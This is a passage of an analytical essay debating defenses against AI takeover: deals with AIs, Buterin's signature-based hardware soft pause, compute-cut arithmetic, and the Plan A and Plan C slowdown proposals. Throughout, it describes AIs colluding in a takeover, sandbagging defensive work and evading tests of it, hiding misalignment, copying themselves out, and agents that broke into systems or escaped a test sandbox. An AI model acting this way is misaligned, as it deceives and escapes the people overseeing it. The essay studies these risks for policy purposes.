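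Finnveden favored offering deals but did not expect them to reliably prevent a takeover. He thought it less than 50% likely that people would credibly offer an AI a large share of all future resources, even if doing so would save them.

Davidson answered that the offer might not need to be so large. An AI that benefited less from each additional resource might accept a modest payment, which a few people could offer without the agreement of all humanity. He also thought people had an advantage in making credible promises, because they could use laws and courts they were committed to upholding. AIs plotting a takeover would be breaking the law and lying to people, so they would have less reason to trust one another. He compared them to revolutionaries who turn on each other after they win.

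Finnveden expected the AIs to rely on power instead of promises. They could arrange for each to still be able to hurt the others after the takeover. People would find it hard to give an AI a similar guarantee. A few individuals could not easily grant it legal rights that later governments couldn't revoke, or weapons to defend itself, though an AI with modest wants might settle for a large amount of Bitcoin.

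People would also have to decide which AIs to believe. Finnveden thought sufficiently advanced AIs could make accusations against one another that people could not judge. Davidson suggested that some evidence would be easy to understand, such as records showing that an AI had tried to copy itself out of its developer's computers. But he accepted that a misaligned AI might deliberately choose a plan too complicated for another AI to explain to people.

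Ruthenis's objection is strongest when people need an AI to fight for them, since the winner might be more powerful than anyone else. It is weaker when people only need information from an AI. If an AI reported a hidden copy, people could check the report, shut the copy down and pay the informer without trusting it with any new power. Such rewards would probably work best before any AI was strong enough to take over alone.

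### Defensive work that an AI does badly

Even an AI that hadn't joined a plot could weaken people's defenses by designing them badly. Davidson's test is meant to catch this by comparing the AI's list of defensive projects with one from human experts. He added that if people noticed the AI holding back and trained it to stop, the training might also remove its misalignment. He expected OpenBrain's employees to want good defenses because they did not want to die, though he doubted the company would make this much effort.

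Kokotajlo expected some employees to conclude that an AI was hostile, but he doubted that they could persuade enough of their colleagues to act. He thought employees would find it hard to tell a hostile AI from one that behaved reasonably but had somewhat different priorities from theirs.

Developers could also give an AI pairs of equally difficult tasks, only one of which would strengthen people's defenses, and check whether it did worse on the defensive ones. Unlike Davidson's test, this would not depend on human experts knowing what a much more capable AI could have invented. But it would work only if the AI did its best on the comparison tasks. An AI that recognized the test could avoid detection by doing equally badly on both.

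## A standby pause on the world's computing power

If people cannot tell which AIs to trust, they could still switch off most of the computers that AIs run on. Buterin proposes preparing a soft pause that would cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for one to two years at a critical moment. Until then, the computers would run as usual.

### Three signatures a week

The simplest preparation would be to make owners register their AI hardware and prove where it is. Buterin also described a more advanced version, in which manufacturers would add a small trusted chip to industrial AI equipment, but not to laptops or phones. Once a week, the chip would check for digital signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The equipment would stop running if any of the three signatures was missing.

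Every device would need the same three signatures, so the bodies could not keep one country's data centers running while shutting down another's. Buterin suggested that the chips could also require proof that the signatures were on a blockchain, where everyone could see them.

The computers would stay on only if all three bodies signed, so any one of them could start a pause by refusing. If each body had an independent 50% chance of refusing in a real emergency, the chance that at least one refused would be 1 − 0.5^3, or about 88%. But the same rule makes false alarms more likely. If each body had a 2% chance per year of refusing by mistake or for political advantage, the world's AI would stop needlessly in about 6% of years.

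A missing signature stops every computer that has the lock, so the signatures can't be used to choose a cut of 90% or 99%. The size of the cut depends on how much of the world's computing power is in machines without the lock.

### Buterin's reasons for a hardware lock

Buterin thought the lock would do developers little harm until someone used it. Because he wanted to stop only 90–99% of computing power, governments would not have to put kill switches in people's laptops or force small countries to take part. He even liked that going online every week for a signature is annoying, because this would make people resist extending the lock to consumer devices.

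His main technical reason was that the quality of AI has depended heavily on computing power through several generations of AI. He thought a 10- to 100-fold cut in computing power could easily decide whether a runaway AI won or lost a fast-moving fight with the people trying to stop it. In Karnofsky's example, a developer with enough computing power to run 300 million copies of an AI could run 3 million after a 99% cut. The copies would still outnumber the people in the US armed forces, but fighting them would be much less hopeless. A limit on training new models would not have this effect, because existing models would keep running.

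Buterin also expected people to use the pause well, writing that a year in "wartime mode" could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. This seems plausible for jobs people can do without AI, such as fitting air filters, but less so for the rest of his programme. That work relies on AI to find software flaws and design treatments, and the pause would take most of that AI away from defenders too.

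### How soon better algorithms would offset the cut

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. The researchers combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, then compared how much computing power models from different years had needed to reach the same point on it.

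At that rate, the time needed to offset a cut is the logarithm of the cut divided by the logarithm of six. Better algorithms would offset a 10-fold (90%) cut in about 1.3 years and a 100-fold cut in about 2.6 years. After that, developers could train models as capable as any they could have trained when the pause began. If algorithms improved 40-fold a year, perhaps because AIs were doing most of the research, those times would fall to about 0.6 and 1.2 years. The 90% cut would then be offset before the end of even the shortest pause that Buterin had in mind.

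The sixfold estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues had suitable data on only three families of models, and their results ranged from no improvement to 50-fold a year. When they looked only at the models with the most efficient algorithms, their central estimate was ninefold, with a range of 3- to 40-fold. The 40-fold rate is hypothetical as a forecast, but it is just inside the range they found for the recent past.

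Buterin called the soft pause a stopgap because he expected that in five years a laptop could probably do anything a supercomputer can do today. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the computing power that a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with the sixfold yearly gain in algorithms, that is a 7.8-fold gain a year, or about 29,000-fold in five years. At that rate, a $2,000 laptop would match a machine that costs about $58 million today in five years, and a $10 billion data center in about seven and a half. Buterin's five years may therefore be too short for the largest systems, but a lock that exempts laptops would eventually stop working.

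### Why the cut might also slow research

Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during the pause, because researchers need computers to test their ideas. The calculation so far assumes that the speed would stay the same. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, used a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labor is the work of human and AI researchers and compute is the computing power available for experiments.

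If the amount of labor stayed the same, a 10-fold cut in compute would slow progress to 10^−0.45 (about 35%) of its former speed. A 100-fold cut would slow it to about 13%. The table shows how many years it would then take for better algorithms to offset each cut.

| Improvement per year before the pause | 90% cut, research at full speed | 99% cut, research at full speed | 90% cut, slower research | 99% cut, slower research |
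|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 | 5.9 | 33 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 20 |
| 9-fold | 1.0 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 17 |
| 40-fold | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 10 |

The slowdown could be greater if AIs did most of the research, because the AI researchers would need chips too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats computing power for experiments and for running AI researchers as separate inputs, and a shortage of either could hold back progress. If both fell 10-fold in Tadepalli's model, research would slow to a tenth of its former speed.

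Nobody has tested such a formula on a cut of 90%, let alone 99%, and economists disagree about its form. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compares two models. In the baseline model, extra research labor can easily make up for a lack of compute. In the second, which accounts for the growing size of the most advanced experiments, extra labor achieves almost nothing without more compute. A soft pause would work much better if the second model is right. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a review, still called the evidence mixed.

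Companies could also protect their research at the expense of their customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that uses 64% of its computing power to make its models more capable and 19% to serve customers. If this company lost 90% of its computing power and put the rest into research, the computing power used for research would fall from 64% to 10% of the original total, a 6.4-fold cut instead of a 10-fold one.

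Even a pause that nearly stopped research might not delay AI for long, because the lock stops chips from running but doesn't stop factories from making more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that the computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If chip production kept up that pace through a two-year pause, developers could start their next training run with 25 times the computing power of their last. They would also have two years of untested ideas to try. They might make up much of the lost progress within months, so people would have to finish their preparations before the signatures resumed.

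### Noticing the danger

For the soft pause to work, people have to notice the danger, agree that it is serious, get a body to withhold its signature and then keep the computers off. Buterin imagined the warning would come when near-superintelligent AI began doing things that risked a catastrophe. Several incidents in 2026 showed how long such a warning might take to reach the people who could act on it.

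In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the Australian government did not learn of this until September. In July, an Anthropic model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable. Neither incident did much direct damage, and neither AI seems to have been planning a takeover, but an AI that was planning one would try harder to stay hidden.

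A delay of two or three months matters more when AI is improving quickly. In three months, algorithms become about 1.6 times as efficient if they improve sixfold a year, and about 2.5 times as efficient if they improve 40-fold. The three international bodies would probably also learn of an incident later than the developer or the affected government, unless the law required developers to report to them directly.

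Warnings do sometimes lead to quick action. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this had forced the company to pause its own model training. He later said that AI development might have to slow down to give society time to harden itself against the new capabilities, which is close to Buterin's reason for wanting a pause. But OpenAI could stop its own training without asking anyone, while the soft pause would also stop the computers of companies and countries that had seen nothing wrong.

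Public test results could provide a warning without relying on companies to report their own failures. In simulations where the speed of AI progress doubled, Ho and colleagues' method detected the change within two or three months. It also gave false alarms in an average of 38% of cases where nothing had changed. The method is reliable enough to justify starting an investigation, but much too unreliable to justify shutting down most of the world's AI.

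### Agreeing to stop

When Buterin published the idea, one critic called it naive because no army would enforce it. According to Coinlive, Buterin agreed that the task was daunting but thought it less difficult than other kinds of pause, because governments would make the crucial decisions before the dangerous period began. After that, a country that wanted to cheat would need months of preparation to manufacture new hardware, and could not just secretly flip a few switches.

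This puts the hardest negotiation at the start, when governments have to agree to install the lock. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimated that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. Parrack thought the US could therefore slow its research without losing its real advantage, which is its computers and not a lead of a few months. But a soft pause would switch off the computers that give the US this advantage.

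Suppose the US has 90 units of computing power and China has 10. An equal percentage cut would leave the ratio at nine to one, but the US would still have reason to worry about chips without the lock. If all the American units were locked and two of the Chinese units were not, China would have two units during a pause and the US would have none. China would have the same worry about secret American chips, and each side could use its suspicion of the other to justify keeping some unlocked chips in reserve.

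An AI might also influence the signatories. If officials trusted it, as they trust Agent-5 in AI 2027, it would only have to persuade the three bodies to keep signing. Buterin's rule helps because the AI would have to convince all three. But a body that refused to sign would face pressure from companies and hospitals that had come to rely on AI, and would have to resist it every week for a year or more.

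The rule gives much less protection against an AI that tries to trigger the pause. If a hostile AI had already copied itself to machines without the lock, and the AIs defending people ran mainly in large data centers, a pause would shut down the defenders and leave the attacker running. The hostile AI would need to influence only one of the three bodies to trigger it.

A misaligned superintelligence could also try to forge the signatures. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #197* that in December 2026 the US government and eight technology companies urged a rapid switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. A lock built into hardware would have to withstand new attacks for as long as the hardware lasted. Manufacturers could make the signature method replaceable, but then an attacker might find a way to replace it too.

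### Chips without the lock

The lock does nothing about chips already sold. Suppose the world's AI computing power triples every year, every chip sold from today has the lock, and nobody throws old chips away. Locked chips would then provide 90% of the computing power after about two years and 99% after about four.

Even then, a 99% cut would leave as much computing power running as exists today, because the total would be a hundred times larger. Four more years of research would also have made the algorithms running on it far more efficient. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) raised this problem in a draft treaty from MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They argued that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They wanted governments to track down existing chips using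 sales records, electricity data, inspections and whistleblower reports.

Armed forces are another possible gap. Buterin designed the signatures to make military exemptions difficult, since no signature could cover military computers alone. But a defense ministry could have a domestic factory make chips without the lock years before any pause. Buterin's point that new hardware takes months to make would not apply to chips already stockpiled.

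He suggested random inspections, which can work well at a known site. If 1% of the chips in a data center had no lock, inspectors who checked 300 chips at random would find at least one of them about 95% of the time. But they first have to know about the data center and be able to get in.

Copied models are even harder to deal with, because a pause does not erase them. Anyone could keep running an open-weight model on unlocked machines, and a thief could do the same with a secret one. A lock that covered only new industrial equipment would also miss much of the hardware at cryptocurrency-mining sites and small cloud providers, where Agent-4 hides in the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario. The pause would still limit how many copies could run and how fast they could improve. It would be most useful before an AI had spread, so people would again need to notice the problem early.

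### Other ways to start a pause

Buterin let the three bodies judge when to pause. In a conditional pause, developers or governments instead decide beforehand what would make them stop, such as a model that can copy itself to other computers and keep itself running there. Development resumes once there is good evidence that the danger is under control. A conditional pause lets researchers study more capable models before stopping, and people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on what to do if it does. But it works only if tests reveal dangerous abilities, and a model that knows it is being tested may hide them.

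Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a conditional limit that does not depend on how a model chooses to behave. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that the limit uses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. AI companies would adopt common limits on loss and would not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their AIs well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea but pointed out that loss does not depend on the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as writing code. A model could therefore become more dangerous without crossing a limit.

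MIRI's draft treaty would begin the halt as soon as countries agreed on it. Scher and colleagues argued against waiting for a warning because nobody can reliably predict when an AI will become dangerous, and because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones. Waiting would also let more chips spread around the world and give governments time to build secret data centers.

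The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Outside monitored sites, it would also ban groups of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Better algorithms would undermine these limits. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, after three years a developer could match a 10^24 run with about 5 × 10^21 operations, which is below the level that needs approval. Scher and colleagues therefore wanted to restrict AI research too. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would instead let an international agency lower its computing limits as algorithms improved. The soft pause has neither safeguard, but it would last only a year or two, whereas the treaty might have to last for decades.

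In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development. They wrote that competition makes each company and country reluctant to slow down alone. They did not say when anyone should use the tools.

Dario Amodei went further that autumn. He called for slower progress in September, and two months later *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law to bring it about. Amodei still considered a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside AI companies. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Companies would also have to wait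 perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help improve later ones.

This waiting period would begin automatically with each major advance, so nobody would have to notice a danger first. But it is about as long as the delays in the Medicare and Philadelphia cases, so a problem that took that long to discover might be found only as the wait was ending.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that such a rule, if it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland thought this version would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four if Anthropic kept to it throughout the takeoff.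 Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the 14-day wait completely inadequate. Even if reaching the most dangerous level took six more generations of models, the waits would add up to only 84 days.

Lifland also estimated that postponing one large training run by six weeks, while research continued, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Cutting the computing power used for research could delay them much longer. Larsen and Dean estimated that a 15% cap on the share of computing power used to make models more capable would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of runaway AI improvement, by roughly a year if it began in January 2027. Companies could use the rest to serve customers or do safety research, so the cap would be much less disruptive than a soft pause. But the chips would stay on, so the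 cap would not reduce the number of copies that a hostile AI could run.

### What exists in December 2026

No government appears to have adopted a standby mechanism like Buterin's, and the technology for it is immature. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that remote attestation, in which a chip proves from a distance what it is running, was in its early stages. They expected inspectors to need physical access to chips at first. In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* said that the world still lacked the tools to slow the most advanced AI deliberately.

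A single country could act with fewer preparations. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argued that the US government could order American companies to slow down almost immediately. For example, it could make them use all their computing power to serve customers until the government had better rules ready. This would require a law and auditors, but no new chips.

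Under Larsen and Dean's plan, companies would record what their chips were doing and independent auditors would check the records. Larsen and Dean thought basic auditing would not be reliable enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to hide research. With extra measures, they thought auditors could keep the error to about 6%.

International preparations are at an earlier stage. According to Amodei, the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline might shorten delays like the one in the Medicare case, but neither government could use it to switch anything off.

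## Slowing down or aligning the leading AI instead of relying on defense

Buterin wants a pause mainly so that people can finish building defenses. Kokotajlo and many others in AI safety would rather use the time to align the world's most capable AIs, because they think people won't be safe otherwise. They also want developers to put off building a superintelligence, since nobody yet knows how to align one. MIRI, which holds a strict version of this view, expects human extinction if researchers build a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, and wants governments to act aggressively enough to prevent that.

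### Armoring the sheep or hunting the wolves

Buterin prefers decentralized defense partly in response to the vulnerable world hypothesis. This is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that science might one day uncover a technology so cheap and destructive that a few people could use it to ruin civilization. Buterin complained that people who discuss this idea often assume that only a dominant power watching everyone could prevent such a disaster. He thought this approach could not work in a world without such a power. For example, if the United States built an AI that could break into any data center on Earth to shut down a dangerous model, China would see it as a weapon aimed at its own data centers and want one too.

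Kokotajlo answered with his comparison to murder, which societies fight by catching murderers because they can't armor everyone. He wanted to choose case by case between stopping the source of a threat and protecting its potential victims, and he thought stopping the source was the right choice for superintelligence.

Catching murderers works because the police are much stronger than any murderer, but a misaligned superintelligence might be stronger than anyone who tried to stop it. Kokotajlo avoids this problem by insisting that the strongest AIs at any given time must be aligned. But then developers have to get alignment right every time a new AI takes the lead, which defenses such as air filters and secure software don't require.

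### Temporary defenses and lasting protection

Defenses can also hold for years and then fail. Suppose a world with strong defenses has a 2% chance each year of losing control to a misaligned AI. It would have an 82% chance of surviving ten years, but only a 36% chance of surviving fifty and 13% of surviving a hundred. An aligned superintelligence might protect people permanently, because it could invent new defenses as fast as anyone invented new threats. If building one carried a one-time 15% risk of catastrophe, relying on defenses would be riskier over any period longer than just over eight years.

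The example assumes that the yearly risk never changes. If defenders learned fast enough to halve the risk every year, the total risk over all future years would be about 4%, and the defenses would be safer than the superintelligence. If new AIs instead kept making attacks easier, the defenses would fail sooner. The argument for lasting protection also assumes that an aligned superintelligence would stay aligned, which Buterin doubts anyone could guarantee.

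Scott Alexander relies on this argument in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He points out that countries might still break treaties, cheat on them or start nuclear wars after people learn to control AI. He calls these problems of misaligned humans, and he would eventually give fully aligned AIs the power to stop them.

### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a slowdown is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. When announcing it, the AI Futures Project stressed that it is a recommendation, not a prediction. The scenario assumes the United States has unusual foresight, while other countries follow their own interests and try to thwart it when that benefits them.

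In one scenario set in the late 2020s, the US government decides it can't slow AI down alone without letting China catch up. It proposes joint regulation, and China accepts, partly because it is losing the race and would gain from a tie. Neither government trusts the other, so the agreement has to work even if both try to cheat. Only a few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, and both countries send inspectors to make sure new chips go only to licensed customers. The two governments also use sales records to find about 98.5% of existing chips and move them to data centers where each country can monitor the other's work. Alexander thought the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare.

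The missing 1.5% of chips is one reason the agreement has a time limit. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculated that a country secretly using this share of its chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive lead. Tadepalli's formula, from the discussion of the soft pause, gives a similar figure. A project with 1.5% of the computing power would take about 16 years to make up the difference if it kept the same research staff and algorithms had been improving sixfold a year before the agreement.

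But Plan A also requires AI companies to publish their research. In Axios' *First look*, Kokotajlo said they should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model. If published methods still improved sixfold a year and a secret project could copy them, it would make up the difference in a little over two years. Plan A would slow public research too, which helps, but its openness would make cheating easier.

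From the early 2030s, the two governments raise a shared limit on how capable AIs may be, stopping mid-decade at about the level of the best human experts. Because these AIs might be misaligned, the governments keep them in data centers whose network connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Guards search visitors for storage devices, and AIs from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behavior. Researchers also deliberately create misaligned AIs to test whether they could break out. The plan doesn't allow a superintelligence yet because none of these measures would contain one.

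A very large number of these AIs then work on alignment. Around 2040, once people are very confident that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over things like nuclear weapons. Presidents and parliaments still make ordinary policy, but an AI could refuse an order to launch missiles for no reason. If researchers haven't solved alignment by then, the pause can continue.

In an 80,000 Hours podcast episode that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) wrote up, Kokotajlo explained why he wanted so much time. A misaligned AI that understands its situation may hide its misalignment until people can no longer correct it, so developers can't just release a model, see what goes wrong and fix it. They may also have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and retrain a model in a different way. He wasn't sure that even ten years would be enough, and thought human researchers alone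 would probably need longer.

Alexander's reasons for not waiting much longer than that are mostly political. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, broke down over the war in Ukraine and expired in 2026. By his count, the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Chips and algorithms would also keep improving until a university could train a dangerous AI, and inspectors could not find every small group of computers. Meanwhile, people would still face other dangers that aligned AI might prevent, such as engineered pandemics.

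Kokotajlo also wanted the slowdown to be reversible. If the agreement collapsed after several years, developers would have 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as they had at the start, and a new race would go much faster than the old one. He therefore wanted governments to be able to destroy the data centers that companies had built since the agreement. This would be hard to carry out, because the country that destroyed its data centers first would be at the other country's mercy.

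Many critics doubt that governments would ever start Plan A. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists the most common objections, including that America would never do it and that China would never do it. Others find the plan much too fast or much too slow. Its writers put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo thought it would still carry about a 15% risk of total catastrophe. Together, these figures imply only a 4–17% chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid catastrophe.

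### Plan C

On the same figures, there is at least an 80% chance that Plan A never happens. Alexander's *Against SURA*, published in the autumn of 2026, argues that people should prepare for that outcome too. "SURA" stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", his name for the view that companies, their employees and even whole countries should stop building dangerous AI whether or not anyone else does.

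As Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander uses "Plan C" for everything that might happen without a global pause. He thinks much of humanity's chance of a good outcome lies there and depends on the leading developers caring about alignment. If the most worried employees resign and the race continues, he argues, less worried people will build the superintelligence.

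In Plan C, as Buterin describes it, the companies that take alignment seriously first get as far ahead of the others as they can. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause. They then focus on making one AI as safe as possible, and release it at the last moment before the less careful companies catch up.

A news report, EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), instead describes the safety-minded companies pushing for a worldwide halt once they are ahead. This mixes up two of Alexander's preferences. In a reply to Buterin quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), Alexander wrote that his first choice is a pause that everyone agrees on, including governments, and his second is a pause among the safety-minded companies.

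The second choice gives researchers only as much time as the companies' lead over everyone else. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a pseudonymous critique by CA23 (2026), argues that Anthropic is following a plan much like this one and will probably have a lead of less than a month. Kokotajlo thought even a few months would probably be too short. If the lead is that short, Plan C will probably work only if alignment is much easier than Kokotajlo expects, or if the companies find some other way to hold back their rivals.

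Alexander defended the plan by comparing it to a just war. He thinks countries should try very hard to avoid war, but he wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender or good people to desert its army. He would also like all countries to give up nuclear weapons together, but he doesn't think one country should disarm while its enemies stay armed.

Pace offered a different comparison. Suppose drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens plans to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them too. In the Ukraine comparison, soldiers defend their country against an army that has already invaded. A company that builds a superintelligence to beat a rival endangers everyone, including people who never agreed to it, and could kill them even if the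 rival never catches up. The cartel comparison therefore seems closer, at least if the company's own AI has a substantial chance of being misaligned.

A leading AI company also has options between racing and giving up. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argued that Alexander had attacked the weakest kind of unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a better version, in which one leading company stops its research on more capable models and moves the staff to alignment and products. If nobody follows, it resumes the research. The company would lose some of its lead but keep its researchers, so it could still fall back on Plan C.

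### Buterin's answer

Buterin based his reply on one of Alexander's own essays, which called logical argument an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right. Violence is a symmetric weapon because it works just as well for bad people as for good ones. Buterin thinks Plan C is symmetric too, since any company or country that believes it is the good side can use the same reasoning to speed up. He saw little practical difference between Plan C and openly nationalistic calls for America to win the AI race.

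His practical objection follows from this. According to EconoTimes, he expected companies that adopted Plan C to become suspicious of one another. One company might see another's faster work or weaker safeguards as a threat, even though both said they were protecting the public. If five companies each consider themselves the safest, each has a reason to race against the other four. The pause in the second step then requires them to trust companies they have just been trying to beat.

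Plan C would also undermine d/acc, because its first step is for a few companies to get as far ahead as possible, and Buterin considers defense unrealistic against anyone with such a lead.

Instead of Plan C, he wants defensive tools spread widely enough that no organization has a decisive advantage. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) adds that he would combine these tools with cryptographic checks, cross-border oversight and public access to models. He distrusts promises that the winners will share their gains, because the sharing could mainly benefit citizens of the winning company's country and leave most other people with no legal claim.

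He also suggested a "transparent sandbox", in which several countries would each hold part of a model's weights. Nobody can run a model with half its weights missing, so one company or government could not use it alone, and a thief would have to break into several places. The model would probably run more slowly because its parts would have to exchange data over long distances. Splitting the weights would not help once anyone could download the whole model. But Buterin ended his essay with what he would do if he were more worried about superintelligence and open-weight models, and he seems to have meant the sandbox for that case.

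These proposals deal mainly with who controls an AI. They offer less protection if the AI is misaligned, since five governments could jointly run a model that was deceiving all of them. They also don't answer Alexander's question about what careful developers should do if the others refuse to stop. According to EconoTimes, Buterin said individual employees could resign and explain why in public, work only on socially beneficial projects, or leave the field quietly.

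### Making matches safe

Michael Nielsen doubts that aligning AIs could keep people safe for long, even if researchers learned how to do it. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that an unrestricted AI will always be easier to build than an aligned one. An unrestricted AI has a clear target, which is to understand the world as deeply as possible. An aligned AI also needs limits on what it will reveal or do, and people disagree about these limits and keep changing them. Armed forces and open-source developers, for example, would set different limits from a company that sells chatbots to the public. Removing the limits can also be cheap. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that retraining an open model to give much more help with making pandemic viruses cost only a few hundred dollars.

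In his 2026 talk, Nielsen compared an aligned AI to a safe match. People prevent fires by using building materials that resist fire, installing alarms and enforcing fire codes, not by trying to invent a match that will light a candle but never burn down a house. Many people dislike the rules, and fire safety is expensive. As of 2014, the United States was spending over $300 billion a year on it, nearly 2% of its economic output.

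He thinks people could protect buildings against germs in a similar way. He credited the researcher Carl Shulman with the half-joking observation that laboratory space secure enough for dangerous airborne germs costs only a few times as much as San Francisco property. People wouldn't want to live in such spaces, but if biological disasters became frequent or severe enough, rich societies could probably afford to secure most of their buildings.

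Nielsen worries that companies have little reason to pay for safety when the harm would come decades later or fall on strangers, as it did with asbestos. They do pay for much of the work on aligning AIs, because customers want models that follow instructions and don't embarrass anyone. Airlines likewise pay for safety because passengers avoid airlines that crash. He also argues that alignment work makes AI more useful, so it speeds up the discovery of dangerous technologies that the world isn't ready for.

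The match comparison works better for misuse than for misaligned AI. Unlike a match or a fire, a misaligned AI has aims and could look for gaps in the defenses against it. Nielsen regards losing control of an AI as one case of a wider problem, that too much destructive power becomes available too easily. He still wants researchers to prevent AIs from going rogue, but as one part of making the world safe.

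The stability of alignment also depends on who can build a powerful AI. Under Plan A, governments would control nearly all the chips, so armed forces and hobbyists could not easily train an unrestricted rival for a decade or two. Under Plan C, other developers would be free to build one soon after the aligned AI came out. To prevent this, the aligned AI or its owners would have to stop everyone else, which would give them the kind of power that Buterin most wants to avoid.

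Nielsen expects civilization will have to solve the alignment problem repeatedly. Even if AIs replaced humanity, they would have to worry about more powerful successors. Alexander's account of Plan A partly allows for this. After the handover in 2040, the AIs in charge could take until 2100 to make sure a superintelligence would be safe, although in the scenario they start much sooner.

### What both sides want

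Despite their argument about sheep and wolves, Kokotajlo and Buterin both oppose a single dominant AI. Plan A reflects this by letting more companies and countries catch up with the leaders, so that competing products are about equally capable. It is also meant to stop either superpower from outgrowing the other. Alexander gives the example of an American economy that grows 150% a year while China's grows 100%. If they started at the same size, the American economy would be about nine times as large after ten years. In the scenario, governments cap growth at one doubling a year.

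Both sides also want more time. Buterin would welcome a few extra years before human-level AI, and Alexander's first choice is a global pause. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) debated which of the two to put money into and persuaded each other on many points.

They differ more over who would be in charge at the end. Kokotajlo told a commenter that he wanted countries to govern AI together, and accepted that this would be a single authority only in the sense that the UN Security Council is one. Another commenter, Noah Weinberger, replied that the council's five permanent members can veto anything they dislike. Plan A gets around the veto by starting with two countries, but the others then join as what Alexander calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They receive data centers, access to AI and a share of the wealth,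 but have little say in when the limit on AI goes up. That would still be a serious flaw for Buterin, who objects to a small group deciding for everyone else.

The planned handover of power to AIs is another difficulty. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes AI companies for heading toward something similar without admitting it. The only better alternative he knows of is not building superintelligence. Buterin's alternative, merging people with AI, would take longer than Mowshowitz expects people to wait.

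Both camps need ways to check what is happening inside a laboratory or data center without giving the inspectors too much power. Kokotajlo wants engineers to start building devices that verify what AI chips are doing, along with auditing tools that protect private data. Nielsen hopes for similar methods in other fields, which could let a company that makes DNA check an encrypted order for dangerous sequences without decrypting it, or let an inspector confirm that a nuclear warhead is real without learning how it works.

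## How fast AI advances and how large a lead becomes

Buterin's defenses work only if someone other than the leading AI has technology nearly as good. Kokotajlo doubts that anyone will, because he expects the leader to pull away too quickly. Who is right depends partly on how closely other developers follow the leader today, and even more on how AI capability grows, because being the same number of months behind can be a trivial disadvantage or a hopeless one.

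### Three patterns of growth

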